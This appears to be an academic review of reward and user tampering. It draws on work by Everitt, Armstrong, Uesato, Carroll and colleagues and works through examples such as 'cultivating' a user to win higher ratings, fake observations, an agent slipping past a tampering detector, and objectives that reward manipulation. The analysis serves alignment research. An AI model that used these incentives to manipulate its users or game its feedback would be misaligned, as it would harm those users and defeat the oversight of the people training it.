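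Direct learners and counterfactual agents can also ignore a user who is right. A direct learner needs a formula for how likely the user is to say or do various things given each possible intended reward function. Its designers must supply the formula, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't check it. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. A counterfactual agent dismisses any correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose a programmer learns from an assistant what good code looks like and starts to demand it. If the safe policy is to do nothing, the programmer would never have learned this under it, so the assistant would keep working to the old, lower standard.

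### What the user can see

To study input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the grid so that the agent can see only four squares. The reward function has the same view and counts the diamonds that appeared when the goal area was last visible. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent's best plan is to cover all four squares with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal.

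Faking has a drawback in this setup, because the fake pictures given to the function also hide the world from the agent. If the agent and the function received separate information, this drawback would disappear and the incentive to tamper would be stronger. An assistant and its user do receive separate information, so the assistant can hide a failed test from the user and still know about it.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, steps to the right and stops. This prevents the tampering, but a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly. With an assistant, the more practical equivalent is probably to show the user the full log of its work as well as its final report. That helps only if the user can follow the log, which gets harder as tasks get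 longer.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed another remedy, which bases the reward on the estimate of the world's state that the agent uses for planning. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still keep track of where the real one is. For this to work, the reward function must read the agent's estimate correctly, or the agent could gain by entering internal states that the function misreads. The estimate must also contain the relevant facts, so the agent's observations must sometimes reveal them.

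Neither remedy protects the reward function itself, so a user who knew every fact about an assistant's work could still judge it by standards the assistant had lowered. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining rewards based on the agent's estimates with the TI-ignoring design to cover both kinds of tampering, but this still requires the implemented reward function to be private.

### Steering what the system learns to want

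Armstrong and colleagues study systems that learn their reward function while acting on it, like an assistant that works out what its user wants during a job. In their main example, a child chooses between careers in banking and medicine. The reward function for bankers is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the one for doctors yields 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever function that parent names.

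Suppose first that the parents always agree, and that both are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The child then discovers a fact about the family that asking cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the environment μ alone fixes the probability of each reward function R, and the history h of actions and observations matters only as evidence about the environment:

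P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ

Now suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother yields 10 instead of 1. This process is *riggable*, because the reward function the child can expect depends on the child's policy.

If the parents' answers are independent and each parent is equally likely to name either career, the process is unriggable, because the child's odds are the same whichever parent it asks. The child can still influence the process, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

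Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can invert the rule so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Either way, the flip is equally likely to make the program earn reward for a white win or for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The program still gains by inverting the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

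A riggable process can make an agent worse off by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father, even though the lost point leaves a future banker or a future doctor worse off. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned never to ask. While undecided, it could collect the banker's money and credit itself with half of the 10 points, minus 0.1 for the move, for a total of 4.9. Judged as a doctor, which is the standard either parent would have given it, the agent scored −0.1 for the same behaviour. An assistant could similarly avoid asking a question whose answer would make its job harder.

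Making the process uninfluenceable would remove these problems, but it would require designers to settle in advance what counts as evidence of the user's wishes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. This warning is relevant to assistants because their users often revise their instructions.

A model can also skew what it learns from people without changing them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either good answers that used the word "AI" or poor answers that didn't. They then ran the usual preference training, with another language model as the judge. The judge tended to favour answers without the word when two answers were otherwise similar, but it preferred the better answers, and these contained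 "AI". The reward model learned to favour the word as well as quality, and the share of answers containing it rose from 19 to 100 percent.

This process looks riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, because the learned reward function depends on the answers the model offers for comparison. It isn't user tampering, since the judge's standards never change. Skewed learning doesn't fully explain the result, because the word also became more common when Hahm and colleagues picked the best of several answers using outside reward models that hadn't learned from this model's answers. They deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training.

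### Feedback on a different action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) begin with the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and might make the user easier to satisfy. They accept that the agent can corrupt any feedback it receives, and try to keep training from reinforcing actions that corrupt it.

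In their method, the supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action is, including its later consequences. At each step, the agent's policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training uses that score only to adjust the probability of the scored action.

To see why decoupled approval helps, suppose an agent can work, which deserves a 1, or tamper, which deserves a 0 but adds 10 to any score it receives at that step. It currently does each half the time. If the agent always gets feedback on the action it just took, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, a question about working gets a 1 when the agent happens to be working and an 11 when it happens to be tampering, for an average of 6. A question about tampering gets a 0 or a 10, for an average of 5, so working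 keeps its one-point lead.

The general proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If δ(k) is the true approval of action k, c is the corruption and π is the policy, the expected training update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The corruption separates from the rest because it depends only on the action carried out, which the agent draws independently of k. The final factor is always zero, so on average the corruption has no effect on training.

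Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The world stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. A standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes. An agent trained on approval of its latest action, without regard to later steps, tampered in 18 percent, and the decoupled version in 6 percent. An agent that received the true reward directly, and so had nothing to gain from tampering, also registered as tampering in 6 percent. Using a trained detector to penalize tampering failed, because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed, and it tampered in 84 percent of episodes. However, the approval came from a neural network rather than a person, and moving a block is much cruder than changing someone's mind.

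Flattery might put a user in a good mood and raise every score, in which case decoupled approval would handle it well. But changing what a person values raises some scores more than others. In the invented weekly example, winning the user over raises the score for cultivation from 3 to 9 and leaves plain help at 6. Suppose each score comes from a new, critical user, and cultivation takes effect before the user gives the score. If the assistant cultivates with probability p, questions about plain help always get a 6, while questions about cultivation get an average of 3(1 − p) + 9p = 3 + 6p, which is more than 6 if p is above one half. Training would therefore steer an assistant that rarely cultivates towards plain help, and one that mostly cultivates towards always cultivating.

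Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises its own approval. They acknowledge that such actions break their assumption, but suspect that the method may still work if the actions are rare enough. The method does work in this example. Decoupling also has a practical drawback, since users must judge a reply they never received and imagine what would have followed from it.

### Is the user part of the reward or part of the environment?

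Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as a present-day case of reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because a recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and nothing the recommender does to its users changes that rule. The users are part of the environment and help determine its next state, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering".

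They list three ways user tampering differs from tampering with a reward function. A recommender user's hidden interests affect the transitions between states, not the reward for a given state. The interests also change in response to recommendations, whereas the intended reward function in Everitt and colleagues' analysis stays fixed whatever the agent does. Recommenders also don't usually try to estimate these interests explicitly.

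Kasirzadeh and Evans think most of the remedies don't transfer to recommenders. The TI-considering, direct learning and counterfactual designs need the uninformative assumption, which fails here because a recommender's state is a record of clicks, and a user's interests affect what they click next. Removing the clicks from the record would leave the recommender with nothing to learn from. They consider the TI-ignoring design more promising because it doesn't need the assumption. It would score recommendations with a fixed model of the user's interests instead of the user's real clicks. But someone who took up politics without prompting from the recommender would still get few political articles unless the model could allow for changes that the recommender hadn't caused.

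Their description of the recommender is correct, but whether to call the user part of the reward function is partly a modelling choice. Everitt and colleagues say that reward function tampering cannot be identified in an ordinary Markov decision process, because someone must first decide which part of the environment counts as the implemented function. A designer who sees each click as the user's verdict on an article could count the user as that part. The designs would still fail, though, because the user's interests affect the next state. If those interests count as the implemented function, the private assumption fails, and the TI-ignoring design needs that assumption too.

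The uninformative assumption also matters less than Kasirzadeh and Evans's argument suggests. Without it, a design loses its guarantee, but this doesn't show that the design would lead to manipulation. The second difference they describe is a more serious obstacle for direct learning, which treats the intended function as a fixed fact that the agent can only discover. If the function represents what the user wants now, and the agent's actions change this, no such fixed fact exists.

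When an assistant's reward is the user's rating, the user's standards directly affect the reward. The user also decides what to ask for next, whether to follow the advice and when to stop. Carroll and colleagues' model allows for both roles, because θ helps determine both the reward for a step and the next state. For assistants, then, Kasirzadeh and Evans are wrong to place the user only in the environment. But they are right that the user's state affects what happens next, and this is enough to undermine the remedies.

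The remedies should work better with paid annotators. An annotator who judges a finished conversation has no influence on what happened in it, so the annotator's standards affect the reward but not the states. This is mostly true also of a user who asks one question, rates the answer and leaves. Everitt and colleagues' analysis therefore applies less well as developers move from annotators' comparisons to ratings from people in long conversations.

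In the weekly example, suppose a designer adopts the TI-ignoring approach and scores all three weeks by the critical user's original standards. Cultivation earns 3 each time, plain help earns 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, and the assistant gains nothing from a more lenient judge. But suppose a won-over user also brings easier tasks, on which plain help would deserve an 8 even by the original standards. One week of cultivation followed by two of plain help then earns 3 + 8 + 8 = 19, so the assistant gains by changing the user even though the user's new opinions don't affect the score.

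A recommender could avoid the incentive to change its reader by scoring articles with a fixed model of the reader's interests, without consulting the reader again. Even with such a model, an assistant would still have an incentive to influence its user, because it depends on the user's next request. To remove that incentive, a designer would also have to estimate what the user would have asked for if the assistant had not changed them. Farquhar and colleagues, whose framework treats several of these designs as special cases, observe that work on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function cannot influence the rest of the state.

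## Which of the user's changing judgments the system is trained to satisfy

If an assistant is scored by its user's original standards, it gains nothing by making the user more lenient, but the user may have good reasons to give those standards up. A piano pupil who has come to value scales would not want a teacher to keep catering to the taste they had as a beginner. When a person's judgments change, a developer who never considers which ones should count still chooses among them by deciding when to collect feedback. Carroll and colleagues (2024) build a model for comparing ways to make this choice.

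### A decision process whose judge can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has a family of them:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes everything in the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change either. R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score the person would give a step when in cognitive state θ.

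Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps the person would live through in a cognitive state other than θ. For example, a sober man can say what his friends should do if he gets drunk, and once drunk he may say something different about the same evening. If we instead added θ to the state of an ordinary decision process, each step would have only one score. The obvious choice would be the score from the person as they are at that step, but this would decide which of their judgments to satisfy without discussing the question.

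In practice, Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person at that moment. A change in θ may therefore reflect a change in values, or only hunger or a new mistake. Removing the effects of hunger and mistakes to find one true reward function would require either a complete model of human error or a person who judges without error, and Carroll and colleagues expect to have neither.

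Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show Bob conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist by then. Conspiracy theorist Bob wants it always to do so. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which makes the problem *normatively ambiguous*. Formally, a DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if there is no policy π such that, for every θ in Θ,

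π maximizes E[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Here Θ includes only cognitive states that some policy could bring about.

Bob's scores, like the weekly assistant's, could also come from a case where the influence is more welcome. Diana is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Because her scores are the same as Bob's, no formula that uses only the scores can both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

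### Eight objectives

Let R(t; θ) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in the θ they use. The sums run over the H steps of the interaction, ξ is the sequence of the person's cognitive states, and "inaction" is a policy of always doing nothing.

| Objective | What training maximizes, on average | Whose judgment counts |
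|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ) | The person at each step, about that step |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(t; θ_H) | The person at the end, about every step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(t; θ₀) | The person at the start, about every step |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) R(t; θ) | The person as they would have been at each step without the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(t; θₜ), using only policies that leave the probabilities of ξ as they are under inaction | The person at each step, whose development the system may not alter |
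| Myopic reward | R(t; θₜ) for the current step alone | The person now, about the present step |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(t; θ*) | One cognitive state θ* that the designer has picked as correct |
| ParetoUD | No sum; the policy must be at least as good as inaction for every θ, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | Every cognitive state the person could reach, each with a veto |

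Some of these objectives already exist under other names. A recommender that adds up clicks over a session uses real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's judgment at that moment. The TI-ignoring design from the work on reward tampering amounts to initial reward. Proposals to serve an idealized version of the user, who knows more and thinks faster, are a form of privileged reward, although nobody can collect ratings from such a person.

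The choice makes a large difference for the assistant that gets a score every week. The table compares four weeks of plain help with four weeks of cultivation, both starting with a critical user.

| Judge | Plain help | Cultivation |
|---|---|---|
| The user each week (real-time) | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 | 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30 |
| The user at the end (final) | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 | 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36 |
| The user at the start (initial) | 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 |

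The assistant does the same work in every row, and the rows differ only in which version of the user judges it. Cultivation scores six points more than plain help under real-time reward and twelve more under final reward, but twelve fewer under initial reward. If the user would have stayed critical without the assistant, natural-shifts reward gives the same totals as initial reward, and the constrained objective rules out cultivation. A myopic assistant also gives plain help, because the critical user rates it 6 and cultivation 3.

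### Why final reward gives a "carte blanche"

Under real-time reward, cultivation earns the assistant only a 3 in the first week, because the user is still critical. Under final reward, the user rates that week after being won over and gives it a 9. Cultivation is therefore the better policy under final reward even if the assistant has only one week, scoring 9 rather than 6. Bob's case is similar. Under real-time reward, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the better policy only if the interaction lasts at least three steps. Under final reward, it is better even in a single step, scoring 100 rather than 10. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores everything the person thought along the way.

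A system that maximizes final reward in effect selects its own judge. Of all the people the user could become, the best one to produce is the one who will give the highest total for what the system can do. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows how little this need have to do with the user's wishes. A person has two possible cognitive states and begins in the first:

| | Leave the person alone | Influence the person |
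|---|---|---|
| First state | 5 | 0 |
| Second state | 25 | 20 |

Influence puts the person in the second state, and leaving them alone returns them to the first. In both states, the person would rather be left alone, so the system clearly should leave them alone. Doing so for all four steps earns 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. Under final reward, the best plan is to leave them alone for three steps and influence them in the fourth, just before the rating, which earns 25 + 25 + 25 + 20 = 95. Carroll and colleagues designed the example to show that real-time reward has the same fault. Under real-time reward, the best plan is to influence the person for three steps and then stop, which earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65.

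Both objectives go wrong here because they compare scores from different cognitive states as though they were on one scale. A user who starts giving 9s may be better off or may just have become a more generous rater. More extreme scores would not solve this, because the original Bob and conspiracy theorist Bob could each keep exaggerating their scores to get their way. So it is no defense of real-time reward to say that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it at −1,000 and the system would have left him alone.

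Training on final reward is better at discouraging influence that people regret by the time they give their rating. In the clickbait example, the best policy under final reward is to serve ordinary news, because disillusioned readers would rate the clickbait poorly. But final reward offers no protection against influence that makes people approve.

### How closely human feedback fits final reward

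The fit is closest when users rate a whole conversation at its end. If a developer trains a reward model on these ratings and then trains an assistant to maximize the predicted rating, the assistant is trained to maximize the approval of users as they are after the conversation, including any changes it has caused in them. If users instead give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each reply, and these ratings are added up over the conversation, the objective is real-time reward. If the developer first learns what a user wants and then trains the assistant on long simulated conversations, the objective is something like initial reward.

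Standard RLHF, in which annotators compare single replies, is harder to classify. Carroll and colleagues offer two readings. If a step is a token (a word or piece of a word), the annotator's cognitive state may shift with each token, and the annotator judges the reply from the state it leaves them in, which makes the training a case of final reward. If a step is a whole reply, the model takes only one action before the verdict, so the same training is myopic. On this second reading, they leave open whether the judge is the annotator before or after the reply. It must be the annotator after the reply, because annotators have to read replies to compare them. On both readings, then, training rewards a reply for winning over its reader, and neither implies that the model would gain from a plan spread over several conversations.

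Reward modelling matches these objectives only under three idealized assumptions. The system's observations must reveal the evaluator's cognitive state, different people in the same cognitive state must change in the same way, and training must cover the situations and people that the system will meet later. The first assumption fails for paid annotators, because the conversation they judge contains no information about them. Carroll and colleagues instead assume that every annotator begins each item in the same cognitive state. Training can then find what persuades annotators on average, even though the model never observes their state.

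They also assume that an annotator scores each reply in the cognitive state produced by that reply alone, then picks the one with the higher score. A real annotator reads both replies before choosing, and a sound reply can expose a misleading one, so comparison probably gives some protection that this assumption leaves out. Because the annotator gives the verdict, training rewards influence on the annotator rather than on the user in the conversation. Tricks that work on annotators may also work on users, but this needs separate evidence.

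If the assumptions fail badly, the learned reward mixes judgments from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a privileged reward whose θ* belongs to nobody. They expect it to create incentives for influence too, because it would avoid them only if the mixture happened to balance a person's conflicting judgments in the right way.

They present these correspondences as informal, and the one for standard RLHF supports a fairly narrow conclusion. An annotator's view of a reply can change a lot in the minute it takes to read it, but their values probably change very little. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, fits the final-reward reading, but a model can also earn approval by flattering the tastes people already have. The final-reward reading is more plausible when conversations are longer and the users themselves do the rating.

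### The case for trusting the later judgment

The usual argument for asking people afterwards is that they know more by then. A music pupil, for example, can tell what scales are for only after learning them. Krister Bykvist, one of the philosophers Carroll and colleagues review, holds that a decision affecting several periods of a life shouldn't rest on the viewpoint of any one moment. He thinks we should ask how the people we might become would evaluate the worlds they find themselves in.

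Earlier judgments are also less stable than they look. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognize them. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was harder. Some seem to have considered fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others' answers varied more or less at random.

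No AI system was trying to change these people, so a disagreement between a user's earlier and later ratings is poor evidence of tampering. It is also poor evidence of learning. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they find that the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

Philosophers and economists have argued over a similar problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised about this test. Some nudges lead to an experience that changes a person's values, and the person then approves of the nudge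 only because of that change. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a passage that makes the same point about ordinary choices, saying that people may be "happy and possibly grateful" after a nudge they did not want beforehand.

Gratitude is therefore weak evidence when the same process could have produced both the change and the gratitude. The pupil and the conspiracy theorist may thank their teachers equally warmly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying a preference that a system has induced with the flourishing that comes from a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. A developer could look for these three conditions as well as gratitude. The pupil who knew what lessons involve and can give up the piano meets them much better than a user whose assistant has made leaving painful.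 A rating doesn't show whether the conditions are met, so the developer would have to measure them separately.

Pettigrew's own approach to personal decisions, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, is to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. In the weekly example, let w be the weight on the won-over user and 1 − w the weight on the critical one. Over four weeks, cultivation is worth

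36w + 12(1 − w) = 12 + 24w

and plain help is worth 24, so cultivation wins if w is more than one half. The average makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w. If the user chooses it after the assistant has won them over, they will presumably favour the person they have become. Carroll and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which is that a person who reassesses the weights at each decision may make plans and then abandon them.

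### Why the initial judgment is no safe refuge

Nothing the assistant does can change what the user thought at the start, but the behaviour that initial reward favours still depends on those starting views. In the weekly example, the user starts out critical, and initial reward favours plain help by 24 to 12. If the user is already attached to the assistant when the developer collects the ratings, initial reward favours cultivation by 36 to 24.

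If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then returns to his original views by chance, the optimal policy is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not fix this reward lock-in, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more of the same. In a more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. It goes on to encourage them, although he would eventually have questioned them by himself.

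In another example, based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a robot helps a human player who cares about the score and about which job they do. The player's reward at each step is the increase in score, plus θ for each onion put in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate of soup delivered. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Suppose the player starts at θ = 0 and, of the two jobs, likes only delivering soup. Every soup takes three onions and one plate, so a player who prefers the onion job can collect more reward. A robot using real-time or final reward may therefore keep the plates out of reach until the player starts adding onions. A robot using initial reward has a reason to stop the player from adding an onion, even when it would help the score, in case the player comes to like that job.

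Preventing a change in someone's values can wrong them as much as causing one. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* calls for AI systems that neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Under initial reward, a system has no reason to let legitimate changes happen.

Optimizing for people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is still to get him writing and keep him at it, even though he will then rate his life at −10 per step. The example can be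 modified to make him arbitrarily miserable.

Derek's misery is a side effect. The assistant would push him just as hard if writing left his ambition intact, so it has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences.

Final reward leads to an even stranger policy, in which the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop. Derek goes back to dreaming of poetry and looks back with approval on all the writing he hated while he was doing it. Real-time reward gets the case right, at least if Derek's happiness should outweigh his ambition, because it counts his suffering as it happens.

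Natural-shifts reward was meant to solve lock-in by using the judgments a person would have reached without the system. Charlie's chatbot would then be judged by the Charlie who had begun to question his habits. But it would get no credit for helping him reach a better view than he would have found alone. Natural-shifts reward also doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left to himself, so the optimal policy is still to make him a poet. The constrained version of real-time reward spares him because it forbids the system from changing the course of his preferences. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, though, inaction is then the only optimal policy.

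### Giving every possible self a veto

The last of the eight objectives accepts influence as long as no version of the person objects. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every θ in Θ,

E[Σₜ R(t; θ) under the policy] ≥ E[Σₜ R(t; θ) under inaction]

The comparison is made within each cognitive state, so it doesn't matter whether a rating of 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. Inaction always passes, since it is as good as itself. ParetoUD therefore adds Pareto efficiency, which rules out a policy if another unambiguously desirable policy is better for some self and worse for none.

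ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career. But both of them and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career and rules out doing nothing.

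The selves rarely agree like this in the other examples. Original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, which leaves only inaction. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge, so she stays on the couch. The more selves a person could become, the more vetoes there are, and one may belong to a self who would exist only through manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and Carroll and colleagues also call this its main weakness. They add that if a system has no action that every self would accept, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

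Pettigrew's related condition for nudges is that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues treat their rule as extending this condition from a single nudge to a whole policy.

The rule can also be too permissive, depending on what counts as "inaction". Suppose both versions of the weekly user would rate a week without any assistant 0. Over four weeks, cultivation scores 12 with the critical user and 36 with the won-over one, so both prefer it to having no assistant. It is also Pareto efficient, since replacing any week of cultivation with plain help would gain three points with the critical user and lose three with the won-over one. ParetoUD would therefore allow the assistant to cultivate the user throughout. If the comparison is with plain help instead, the critical user's objection rules out even one week of cultivation. A useful enough assistant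 can therefore manipulate the user a good deal and still satisfy the rule, unless its designers compare it with an honest assistant.

### Asking people how they want to change

All eight objectives use people's judgments about what the system does. People also have views about what they should become, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that only these views can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and a recommender that hid mushroom recipes from this author would make that harder.

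People also care how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin call this a preference-change preference. The term comes from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. A person might welcome a new taste that came from practice but not want the same taste if someone else had engineered it. Ratings of the outcome can't capture this difference.

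Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user should ask for consent before showing it. Film classification already warns viewers what a film contains, although not how it will change them. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it. A user who had watched several musicals from the 1970s could say whether this reflected a real taste or was a coincidence.

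Relying on consent is difficult because nobody can yet reliably predict how one video or reply will change a person's tastes. Consent also returns authority to the present self, which brings back some of the problems of initial reward. Derek would agree to become a poet, but Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, would refuse any material that might change his mind. Philosophers have discussed at length what is rational for people whose values change, but as Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, they have hardly considered what such change means for autonomy.

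Meta-preferences can also change. Ashton and Franklin believe these are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They concede that a recommender could still try to change a user's meta-preferences and then obtain consent for everything else, and they leave open how hard this would be.

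A DR-MDP can represent such preferences only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another, so that a person could object to a change as such. But if the objection is only one more term in the sum, enough later reward can outweigh it. Suppose the critical user subtracts 10 points for being won over. Over four weeks of real-time reward, the total for cultivation falls from 30 to 20, which is less than plain help earns. Over six weeks, cultivation earns 3 + 9 × 5 − 10 = 38 and plain help earns 36, so the assistant still gets more reward by cultivating the user.

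*Constructive Alignment* avoids this by treating meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do. The system maximizes its best estimate of the user's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy every limit. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the user's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged at the end, stay below a threshold. By itself, this limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a user whom the assistant has thoroughly won over will be satisfied.

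The other limits have to make up for that. Besides capping how far preferences may move from a baseline, *Constructive Alignment* requires that the system not make people more mistaken about the facts behind their preferences. If bₜ is such a belief at time t, its expected error may not grow:

E[error(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(bₜ)

This would stop an assistant from falsely reassuring Alice about her health to make her content with fast food, but not from winning over a lonely user through constant warmth without ever saying anything untrue.

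## Whether short horizons or delayed ratings remove the incentive

Developers who train a system on users' ratings choose the horizon over which rewards count and the delay between an action and the user's rating of it. Both choices affect whether changing the user increases the system's reward. A short horizon might stop the system from acting to influence users' future opinions, while a long delay might give users time to find out how well the system served them.

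A system's horizon is easy to confuse with the delay before its outputs are rated. Suppose a developer asks users to rate each piece of advice a month after receiving it, and uses the rating only to reinforce or discourage that advice. The system counts as myopic because its horizon is a single step. But the rating reflects everything the advice did during the month, including any change in the user. Training would therefore reinforce advice that changes users within a month in ways that lead them to rate it higher.

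### Horizon and delay in the weekly example

In the invented weekly example, plain help always earns a 6, while cultivation earns a 3 from a critical user and a 9 from a user it has already won over. If the user scores each week as it ends, before the change takes effect, H weeks of plain help earn 6H and H weeks of cultivation earn

3 + 9(H − 1) = 9H − 6

Cultivation earns more than plain help if H is greater than 2, and both earn 12 over two weeks. If the weeks go on forever and training discounts later scores by a factor of γ per week, plain help earns 6/(1 − γ) and cultivation earns 3 + 9γ/(1 − γ). Cultivation then earns more if γ is greater than one half. At γ = 0.9, plain help earns 60 and cultivation earns 84.

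Both thresholds depend on how the cost of winning the user over compares with the gain afterwards. If the cost is c points in the first week and the gain is g points in every later week, cultivation pays when

H > 1 + c/g, or, with discounting, γ/(1 − γ) > c/g

Here c and g are both 3. If a won-over user gave cultivation a 30 instead of a 9, g would be 24, and any γ above one ninth would favour cultivation. Heavy discounting therefore protects the user only when the gain is modest. A one-week horizon works whatever the size of the gain, because later scores don't count.

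That protection disappears if the user scores each week's work a week late, when cultivation has already taken effect. The table lists the totals for plain help first and cultivation second.

| Horizon | Score given before the user changes | Score given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 and 3 | 6 and 9 |
| 2 weeks | 12 and 12 | 12 and 18 |
| 3 weeks | 18 and 21 | 18 and 27 |

With a horizon of one week, the delay alone reverses the result. A short horizon protects users only if they judge an action before it changes them. Recommenders can come close to this, since a reader clicks on a headline before reading the article, but an assistant's user rates a reply only after reading it.

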